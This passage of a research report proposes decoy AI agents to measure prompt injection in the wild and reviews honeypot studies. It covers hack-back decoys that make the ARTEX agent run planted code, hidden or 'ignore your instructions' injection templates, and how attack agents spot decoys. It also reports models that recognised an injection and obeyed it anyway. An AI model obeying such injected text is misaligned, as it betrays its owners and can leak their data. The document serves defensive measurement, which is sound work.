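The regulation normally requires an operator to tell people that it is collecting their data, which is awkward for a hidden decoy. It makes an exception for data obtained from someone other than the person it concerns, if informing that person would take disproportionate effort. This might cover colleagues named in a coding session. The exception does not apply to data collected directly from a visitor, unless national law provides one.

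Replacing IP addresses with codes lowers the risk, but simple codes are easy to reverse. An operator might use a hash, a standard function that turns any text into a fixed-length code. The older IPv4 system has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a computer that tries a billion a second could match every code to its address in under five seconds. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this for anyone without the key. Two networks that share the key can still find visitors they have in common, as capture-recapture requires. The codes remain personal data for whoever holds the key, and deleting the key at the end of the study makes the addresses much harder to recover.

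### Observing or striking back

Some decoys attack the attacker. ARTEX, the open-source agent whose users appeared in Amazon's decoy logs, is an obvious target for such decoys because criminals have used it widely. The FBI warned in November 2026 that criminals had been using it to attack organisations since at least August. In one set of attacks, intruders copied personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial firms.

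NebuSec, a San Francisco security company, released seven decoys designed to make the AI hacking tool ARTEX run code NebuSec had written. A laboratory run counted as a success only if four separate tasks finished, according to David's *ARTEX Honeypots* (2026). The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that the first six decoys succeeded in 33 of 36 runs and the seventh in all eight. The code ran in the same container as the ARTEX operator's passwords and keys, but NebuSec didn't show that the code could break out onto the underlying machine.

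NebuSec chose the scenarios itself and tested one version of ARTEX with two models, so the results don't show how many real attackers such decoys would catch. All eight prompt injections that directly told the agent what to do failed, so the decoys that worked didn't depend on the agent obeying hostile instructions.

One argument for striking back is that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, which leaves the police little time to act. The container might also hold evidence of who the attacker is and which organisations he has already broken into. It could also show that two source addresses use the same model key, which would give an analyst good reason to count them as one campaign.

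But the container may not belong to the attacker. Criminals often work from hijacked machines, so code meant for them could run on an innocent company's server. ARTEX is a testing tool, so its user may also be a legitimate security tester who was given the wrong address. And if the container holds stolen records, copying its contents also gives the decoy's operator the victims' private data.

Retaliating against an attacker carries serious legal risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK Computer Misuse Act prohibit unauthorised access to computers, and neither has a general exception for victims who retaliate. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have created a limited exception, but neither passed. It would be risky for an operator to rely on the defence that the attacker's own agent chose to run the code, because the operator planted the code for that purpose and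 the agent's owner never agreed to it.

NebuSec describes its decoys as "Honeypots that hack the hacking agent back" on the project's code page, *ArtexPot*. It says they are only for research and demonstration, and warns that unauthorised hacking back is illegal in many places. NebuSec designed its public decoy to collect basic information and then disconnect. This limits the damage, but running code on someone else's machine to collect that information could still count as unauthorised access.

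Canary credentials provide some of the same information with much less risk, because the alert comes from the service where the thief tries to use them. hrbrmstr's canaries exposed a machine that the decoys had never logged, without running anything on it. Tracebit, which sells canaries, reports in *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* that it ran ARTEX 59 times in Amazon's cloud. Every run touched a canary, most within five minutes. If the runs were independent, the true rate in that test environment is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. Tracebit built the environment and placed the canaries, so the rate in an ordinary company's network could be lower. Jungco (2026) reports in *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Can Be Hacked* that an expert at the security company Arctic Wolf advises putting detection, prevention and containment first.

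## How decoy agents could estimate prompt injection in the wild

Researchers can't yet use data from any of the deployments to estimate how often someone will try to hijack a particular AI agent. To do so, they would have to monitor agents of the same kind, save the hostile text, and record how many agents attackers could reach and for how long.

| Deployment | Channel seen | Unit counted | Hostile prompts recorded? | Denominator |
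|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade's login decoy | Remote login | Login attempts | No, the decoy supplied the prompt | Over 21 million attempts |
| Ollure, by Elzer and colleagues | Model server | Requests, addresses | Yes | 336 sensor-days |
| InferD, by Hammouchi and Lenzini | Model servers, gateways and similar services | Requests, addresses | Yes | About 56 sensor-days |
| Vectoral's decoys | Model servers and gateways | Requests, addresses | Yes | About 392 sensor-days |
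| Pillar's decoys, by Cohen and Fogel | Model and tool servers | "Attack sessions", undefined | Some | 40 days |
| GreyNoise's MCP decoys, 2025 | Tool servers | Attacks specific to MCP | None arrived | None in its summary |
| MCP decoy of May to July 2026, reposted by OffSeq | Tool server | Sources, tool calls | No model to prompt | About 1,000 sources, at most 92 sensor-days |
| AWS's MadPot | Several kinds of AI software | Attempts on known flaws | From some agents | None in press reports |
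| Wiz's decoys | Agent platforms and other AI software | None published | Not for the suspected injections | 90 days |
| Sekoia's decoy | Agent platform | One intruder | In part | One server |
| Web search by Khodayari and colleagues | Web pages | Instructions, pages, hosts | Yes | 1.2 billion addresses |
| Web search by Google | Web pages | Percentage growth | Yes | 2 to 3 billion pages a month, but no counts |

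*The denominator is the amount of exposure by which a reader could divide the count.*

Almost all the usable rates come from model servers and web pages. But a model server usually has no instructions from anyone else for a visitor to override, and an agent may never read the web pages. Wiz and Sekoia ran agent platforms, which are closer to the e-mail assistant, but neither gives a rate. No row in the table covers an agent's mailbox.

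The decoy deployments that can be compared have similar results only for general traffic. Elzer and colleagues describe another decoy, HIVE-AI, which imitated five AI services at one site and logged 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days. That is 834 requests per sensor-day, close to Ollure's 866. Most requests to Ollure were only for information, such as which models it had, so the similar rates don't help estimate prompt injection.

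Researchers could use a network of decoy agents to estimate prompt injection in the wild. The design below combines methods from several studies, which proposed only the steps credited to them. Each decoy is a working agent with a narrow job, such as answering a small firm's e-mail. It holds fake data that looks worth stealing, and simulated outside services keep its actions from harming anyone.

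### Attempts, tasks and campaigns

"How often does prompt injection happen?" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own measurement.

One quantity decoy agents could estimate is how many prompt injection attempts an agent receives in a month. An attempt is text that reaches the agent and contains a command to do something its owner's instructions don't allow. If the same source sends the same text several times in a day, the operator counts it once. Fifty decoys running for three months provide 150 agent-months, so if they record 30 attempts, the rate is 0.2 per agent per month. The operator should report direct and indirect attempts separately, because an agent with no public chat page can receive only the indirect kind.

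Another is the chance that a single task meets an injection. A task is one request from the owner, and the agent may read many pages or messages to complete it. If a share q of the items it reads are hostile, and it reads k items chosen independently, the chance of meeting at least one hostile item is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about eight pages per million. An agent that read 20 random pages per task would therefore meet one in about every 6,250 tasks, or about once in ten months at 20 tasks a day. Only about 1% of the instructions in their collection tried to run a harmful command or steal data, so at the same rate the agent would meet one of those once in several decades.

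Real agents don't read random pages. The same study found that planted instructions were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000 and 1 million. An agent that mostly reads well-known sites should encounter fewer planted instructions than the average suggests. But sites for job listings, shopping and web hosting had higher rates even among popular sites, and people may well send agents to those. Hostile pages are also clustered by site. If all 20 pages came from one site, and either all or none of them were hostile, the chance per task would be 8 per million instead of 160.

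The operator could measure this chance directly by collecting typical tasks from people who use agents, removing private details, and having the decoys carry out the tasks. The decoys would record everything they read. These tasks would also take the decoys to a realistic mix of popular and obscure sites, which a random sample of pages can't provide.

The number of active campaigns, a third quantity, can change independently of the other two. One attacker who doubles his output raises the attempts per agent without adding a campaign. To count campaigns, the decoy operator has to decide which attempts belong together. Khodayari and colleagues grouped instructions into one template when the overlap between their main words exceeded 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which reduced 15,387 instructions to 363 templates. But strangers copy each other's wording, so the decoy operator should also look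 for links that unrelated attackers are less likely to share, such as a payment address, a domain that receives stolen data, or a canary credential that the same person later uses.

Once campaigns are identified, the operator could split the decoys into two groups and use capture-recapture to estimate how many campaigns both groups missed. Ollure's published totals allow a rough trial of the method, using addresses instead of campaigns. Its low-interaction decoys recorded 1,799 addresses and its medium-interaction decoys recorded 1,859. Together they recorded 2,793 different addresses, so 865 must have visited both kinds. The estimated total is 1,799 × 1,859 / 865, or about 3,870, which would mean the decoys recorded 72% of the addresses. The method's usual biases apply, and any scanner that changed address between visits would raise the estimate.

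### Weighting decoys by how people use agents

Some agents attract far more attempts than others. In an invented example, 90% of agents work behind a login and face 0.2 attempts a month, while 10% have a public chat page and face 5. The average agent then faces

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.68 attempts a month.

An operator who ran equal numbers of both types and took a simple average would report 2.6, nearly four times the correct figure of 0.68. The small exposed group contributes 0.5 of that 0.68. A typical owner, whose agent works behind a login, should expect 0.2.

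In general, if type i makes up a share wᵢ of agents in use and receives rᵢ attempts a month, the average is Σ wᵢrᵢ. Running equal numbers of each type is not itself a mistake, as long as the operator applies the weights afterwards. If attempts arrive independently, the standard error of the weighted average is

√(Σ wᵢ² rᵢ / tᵢ),

where tᵢ is the number of agent-months spent on type i. With 1,000 agent-months split equally, the standard error in the example is 0.021. If the operator instead matched real use and gave 900 agent-months to the private type and 100 to the public one, it would rise to 0.026. The public type varies more, so it needs more than its share of decoys.

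The weights are harder to obtain than the rates. The average would be 0.44 if public agents were 5% of the total instead of 10%, and 1.16 if they were 20%. The difference between those averages is far larger than the sampling error.

Existing surveys provide poor weights because they mostly count software and servers. Wiz reports that 90% of cloud environments run self-hosted AI software, 81% use managed AI services and 63% host their own models. The categories overlap, and an environment with one test agent counts as much as one with thousands of busy ones. Internet scans miss MCP servers that run locally or inside a trusted network, and Censys says MCP servers are generally meant to run that way.

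Companies that sell agents could supply better weights by publishing only two figures from their usage records: the share of active agents that read e-mail, browse the web, work on code or answer strangers, and the number of tasks of each kind. Until they do, the operator should publish a rate for each type so that owners can look up the agent most like their own. The operator should also leave types without a decoy out of any overall average, since counting them as having no attacks would bias the result, and list the types left out.

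### When the decoys record nothing

Many types of decoy agent may go months without an attempt. An empty log still limits how common attacks can be. Suppose each of n independent trials has the same chance p of producing an attempt. The probability of no attempts in all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which an empty log would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

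Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

By the rule of three, if decoy agents complete 3,000 tasks without meeting an injection, the chance of meeting one on any given task is at most about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. For attempts that arrive over time, the upper limit on the rate is three divided by the total time observed instead of the number of tasks, as it was for GreyNoise's empty MCP decoys.

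In eight weeks, InferD's single server recorded no sessions in which a visitor made several tool calls in sequence. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 / 56 sessions a day, or about 1.6 a month, so a study this short can't rule out that such sessions were fairly common at similar servers. Hammouchi and Lenzini apply the null result only to their own deployment, partly because the visitors most able to run such sessions could also tell that InferD had no model behind it and leave. If InferD would have recorded only half of such sessions, the bound doubles to about 3.2 a month.

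The trials must also be independent, but decoys are rarely attacked independently. If 100 decoys sit in groups of ten, and an attacker who finds one member of a group always finds the other nine, the network provides only about ten independent trials per month. Three months without an attempt would then rule out rates above 0.1 attempts per agent per month, rather than 0.01. Spreading the decoys over more providers and regions would tighten the bound more than adding decoys to an existing group.

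### Randomising what attackers see

A decoy's location, search engine listing and apparent value all affect who attacks it. An operator can measure these effects by assigning the features at random. For example, two regions, listed and unlisted decoys, and high and low apparent value make eight combinations, so eighty decoys would allow ten of each.

In this arrangement, every decoy contributes to every comparison. To estimate the effect of listing, for example, the operator compares all 40 listed decoys with all 40 unlisted ones, which have the same mix of regions and values. Attack counts are often very uneven, so a standard formula may understate the uncertainty. It is safer to shuffle the "listed" and "unlisted" labels among the decoys 10,000 times and count how often chance alone produces a gap at least as large as the observed one.

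The decoys should differ in how valuable they look to an attacker, but the agents should all do the same job. For example, half might answer e-mail for an invented bakery and half for an invented payments company, using the same model and tools. A mailbox could count as "listed" if its address appears on a company website.

Ollure's four decoys formed a small version of this arrangement, with only one decoy in each combination. At the cloud site, the low-interaction decoy received 2.3 times as many requests as the medium-interaction one. The ratio would be 1.4 without the address that sent the low-interaction decoy the most requests. With ten decoys in each combination, the operator could see whether such an active visitor was typical.

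Hammouchi and Lenzini propose some of these steps for InferD. They would spread copies over different regions and networks to separate worldwide scanning from local campaigns, and plant fake credentials where thieves collect leaked ones. They would also imitate a real model's delay, because an answer within milliseconds would reveal the decoy. To estimate frequency, the operator should keep the decoys with planted credentials separate from the rest, because the planting itself attracts visitors.

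### Pairs that differ in how recognisable they are

The operator also needs to know how many attackers recognise the decoys and leave. A laboratory test could follow *Honeyval*, in which Vero and colleagues ran AI attackers against both decoys and real applications. They also ran ordinary functional tests on the decoys, because a decoy that doesn't do its supposed job is easy to spot.

A decoy agent could go through the same test before deployment. The control would be a genuine agent that does the same job and whose owner agrees to the experiment. If attackers call both agents traps equally often, the decoy has no obvious feature that identifies it as a decoy.

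Laboratory attackers may behave differently from real ones, so the operator should also deploy pairs of decoys that are identical except that one shows a known sign of being a decoy, such as a default name from a decoy program's public code. If the decoy with the sign records 40 completed attempts and the one without it records 100, the sign probably drove away about 60% of the attackers who would otherwise have stayed.

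Comparing a disguised decoy with one that shows a telltale sign doesn't reveal how many attackers recognised both. If 100 attackers target the disguised decoy, and laboratory tests suggest that another 20% of the total would recognise it and leave, the estimated total rises to 125. Equal counts could mean that attackers don't check for decoys, or that they check for something both decoys share. The operator would learn more from several kinds of pair, each testing a different sign.

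### A scale for sophistication

Whether attacks are becoming more skilful is a separate question from how many there are. The operator could give each attempt four scores.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailoring | Would suit any AI system | Aimed at a type of agent or tool | Uses details about this agent or its owner |
| Disguise | Plain instruction | Hidden from people or encoded | Looks like a normal part of the agent's work |
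| Steps | One action | Two linked actions | Three or more actions, each depending on the last |
| Adaptation after failure | Repeats the text or leaves | Changes the wording | Changes the method in response to what happened |

*A proposed scale for scoring prompt injection attempts.*

The most common template in the study by Khodayari and colleagues tells a model to ignore its instructions and return a list of random numbers. It would score 0 for tailoring and steps. If it sat in a page header that browsers don't display, it would score 1 for disguise. Some pages in the study hid an instruction by combining tiny text, matching colours and overlapping elements. These would also score 1 for disguise, because all three tricks hide the instruction from people without making it look normal to the agent.

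A planted web page can't be scored for adaptation if its author never learns whether it worked. The operator should leave that score blank, since a zero would make web attacks look less skilful than attacks by e-mail or chat. The four scores are also more useful separately than as a total. Two very different attacks could both total 2, such as an e-mail that names the owner's accountant but asks for one simple action, and a generic text that asks for a long chain of actions.

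Hammouchi and Lenzini instead rank visitors in five classes, from lowest to highest: indiscriminate scanners, people who catalogue servers, those who abuse credentials, those who exploit flaws, and those who hold long sessions with tool calls. This ranking suits a decoy server, but it reflects what visitors do more than how well they do it, so a beginner who starts a ready-made hacking agent would land in the top class.

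Technical vocabulary can also mislead a scorer. One visitor sent Ollure a series of requests labelled with the catalogue numbers of known software flaws, but some of the numbers didn't exist or referred to something unrelated. Scores should depend on what the text would make an agent do. Even then, they don't measure the attacker's skill, because a language model can write a tailored message for someone who has none.

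Two people should score the same sample independently, without knowing when each attempt arrived or which decoy received it. Otherwise, a scorer who expects attacks to improve might score later ones higher. Khodayari and colleagues divided their material between two reviewers and checked 200 random entries from each, which would be enough to find any serious disagreement. An operator with too many attempts to read could have a language model score the rest, but some would contain instructions meant to hijack that model. HIVE-AI also uses a language model to analyse its logs, so its developers concentrated on this problem.

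### Replaying captured injections

An attack can score highly on the scale and still fail. To measure how well attacks work, the operator can replay them on a fixed set of models, with the same tools and simulated services each time. The set should be mainly models whose weights the operator can download and keep, because companies withdraw the models they host. Adding a few current models would show the risk to agents in use today.

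Khodayari and colleagues did something similar with 13 models, although each model only had to summarise a page. They recorded whether the model obeyed the injection and whether it pointed it out. Closed-source models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of responses, and small open models in 4.8%. In six cases, a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway. A replay should therefore record separately whether a model recognises an injection and whether it obeys it.

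To test whether an injection written for one agent works on another model, the operator should restore the context the decoy had when the message arrived and change only the model. Otherwise, a message that tells a bakery's assistant to change a supplier's bank details, for example, will do nothing to a model that has no e-mail, suppliers or payment tool.

The measured success rate also depends on whether the replay counts each text once or each time it arrived. Suppose one template arrived 900 times and never works, and 100 other texts each arrived once and work 10% of the time. If the operator replays each distinct text once, the expected success rate is about 9.9%, which describes the range of attacks that attackers have written. Weighting by arrivals gives 1%, which describes the attempts an agent receives.

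### An unchanged panel beside an updated one

An operator could track change over time with two panels of decoys. One would keep the same model, software, tools, instructions and rules for recognising an attempt. The operator would revise the other every three months to resemble the agents people were using by then.

If the updated panel alone records more attempts, attackers may be following users to new software, or they may have learned to recognise the old decoys. Fresh copies of the old decoys at new addresses, together with the recognisable and disguised pairs, would help distinguish between these explanations.

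Each time a decoy agent is updated, the old and new versions should run side by side for a month. Suppose the old version records 20 attempts in that month and the new one records 30, and the new version then records 45 in a later month. The new version attracts 1.5 times as many attempts under the same conditions, so 45 corresponds to 30 on the old scale, and the real increase is 50%. Joining the two series without this adjustment would show a rise from 20 to 45, or 125%.

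Decoys that change during an attack would not fit in the unchanged panel. AgentSnare, for example, adds fake files and services based on what the attacker has done so far, according to Pasquini and colleagues. This may keep an attacker busy longer, but two attackers with the same skill might face different decoys.

The unchanged panel has some precedent in web searches. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying that it found its 32% rise in malicious cases by repeating the same scan. Repeating a scan avoids a false rise from a better detector, but it can also hide a real one, because the count falls if attackers stop using the phrases on the list. The operator should store all the original text so that it can apply new rules to earlier months as well.

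Counts of planted instructions also need to separate new ones from old. Khodayari and colleagues checked older copies of pages and found that 93% of the copies from three months earlier already contained an instruction, as did 77% of those from six months earlier. A search repeated every month would mostly find the same pages again, so a burst of new attacks might barely change the total. Recording when each instruction first appears would make the burst visible.

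The more attempts the panels record, the smaller the change they could detect. With 68 attempts in each of two months, and independent arrivals, the standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is √(1/68 + 1/68), or about 0.17. The second month's count would have to be about 40% higher than the first's for the difference to be clear at the usual 95% level. If each period were three months long, a rise of about 21% would be enough. But if each month's attempts came from only ten campaigns of similar size, the campaigns would be the independent events, and attempts would have to rise about 2.4-fold from one month to the next.

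### Attackers who choose their targets

Someone who wants a particular company's secrets will write to that company's agent and ignore one with no customers, colleagues or past. An operator can give a decoy some history, such as a website, a few months of ordinary correspondence and accounts that other decoys contact regularly. Randomising this history across decoys would show how much it matters to opportunistic attackers. A careful attacker could still check the company register or telephone a customer.

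Even perfectly disguised decoys could miss targeted attacks, because these may be very rare per agent. If they reach one agent in 10,000 each year, 100 decoys would have only about a 1% chance of receiving one in a year. When no attacks are observed, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the attack rate, but only for agents like the decoys. If nobody would choose the decoys as targets, the bound doesn't apply to agents that attackers would choose.

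Data on targeted attacks would have to come from real agents. Owners could allow a program to save suspected injections and delete everything else. If each year brought one targeted attack per 10,000 agents, a group of 50,000 agents would receive about five a year. The owners could also add a fake tool server with an attractive name to the list of servers their agents can use, and investigate any call to it.

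Data from volunteers could also correct the decoy rate. If volunteers' real e-mail agents received 0.5 opportunistic attempts a month and decoy e-mail agents received 0.2, the operator would multiply the decoy rate by 2.5 for that type of agent. The correction would be approximate, because volunteers may take more care than other owners. Without volunteers, the design measures only opportunistic attacks, and its results should be labeled that way.

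### Probes from researchers

Decoys will also collect test injections sent by security researchers. These can be hard to tell from attacks because researchers and criminals use the same public services to check whether a command ran.

A decoy agent that reads the web will also encounter other people's decoys. Of the 15,387 planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, 598 were traps meant to make an AI visitor reveal itself, for example by contacting an outside address. Another 2,499 instructed any AI reader to include a certain word or phrase in its answer, usually so that a site could detect automated visitors. Together these make up about a fifth of the collection. They are injections, since they are meant to override what the agent's owner asked for, but few owners would call them attacks.

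The operator should label each attempt as hostile, as research or defence, or as unclear, and publish a range for the number of hostile attempts. If 40 of 100 attempts are clearly hostile and 35 are unclear, the range is 40 to 75. Later behaviour, such as the use of a stolen canary credential, can narrow the range. Researchers could also give decoy operators a private list of the markers they put in their test messages.

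Researchers' attempts distort trends more than a single estimate, because interest in prompt injection among researchers could double in a year while the number of criminals stays the same. A rise that appears only among attempts of unclear origin should count as weak evidence that criminal attacks are increasing.

### What publication gives away

Once an operator explains how the decoys work, attackers can learn to avoid them. Published clues raised the rate at which one AI hacking tool recognised decoys from 19% to 97%. If they did the same for every attacker, and everyone who recognised a decoy left, completed attacks in the log would fall by 96% even if the number of attackers stayed the same. Pasquini and colleagues also cite attack agents that can skip a machine if they suspect it is a decoy.

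If researchers kept a decoy's code and data secret, others couldn't check their results. Elzer and colleagues published both for Ollure, with the source addresses disguised, so anyone can test how they sorted the prompts. But attackers can also look up which questions Ollure can answer, then ask a different one to test whether they have reached a decoy.

An operator could immediately publish the definitions, weights, counting rules, scores and number of agent-months, but keep the decoys' addresses, invented companies and fake data private until it retires those decoys. It could publish captured prompts after a few months, once it had removed private details and any text that would identify a working decoy.

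It would also help to run a few decoys on different software and publish nothing about them until the study ends. Suppose attempts on the disclosed decoys fall from 100 a month before publication to 40 after it, while attempts on the undisclosed ones fall from 50 to 45. The second drop suggests a general decline of 10%, which alone would have left the disclosed decoys with 90 attempts. Publication would then account for most of their decline, and the operator could correct their later counts by multiplying by 90/40, or 2.25. This works only while the undisclosed decoys stay unknown, and the correction would be rough with counts this small.
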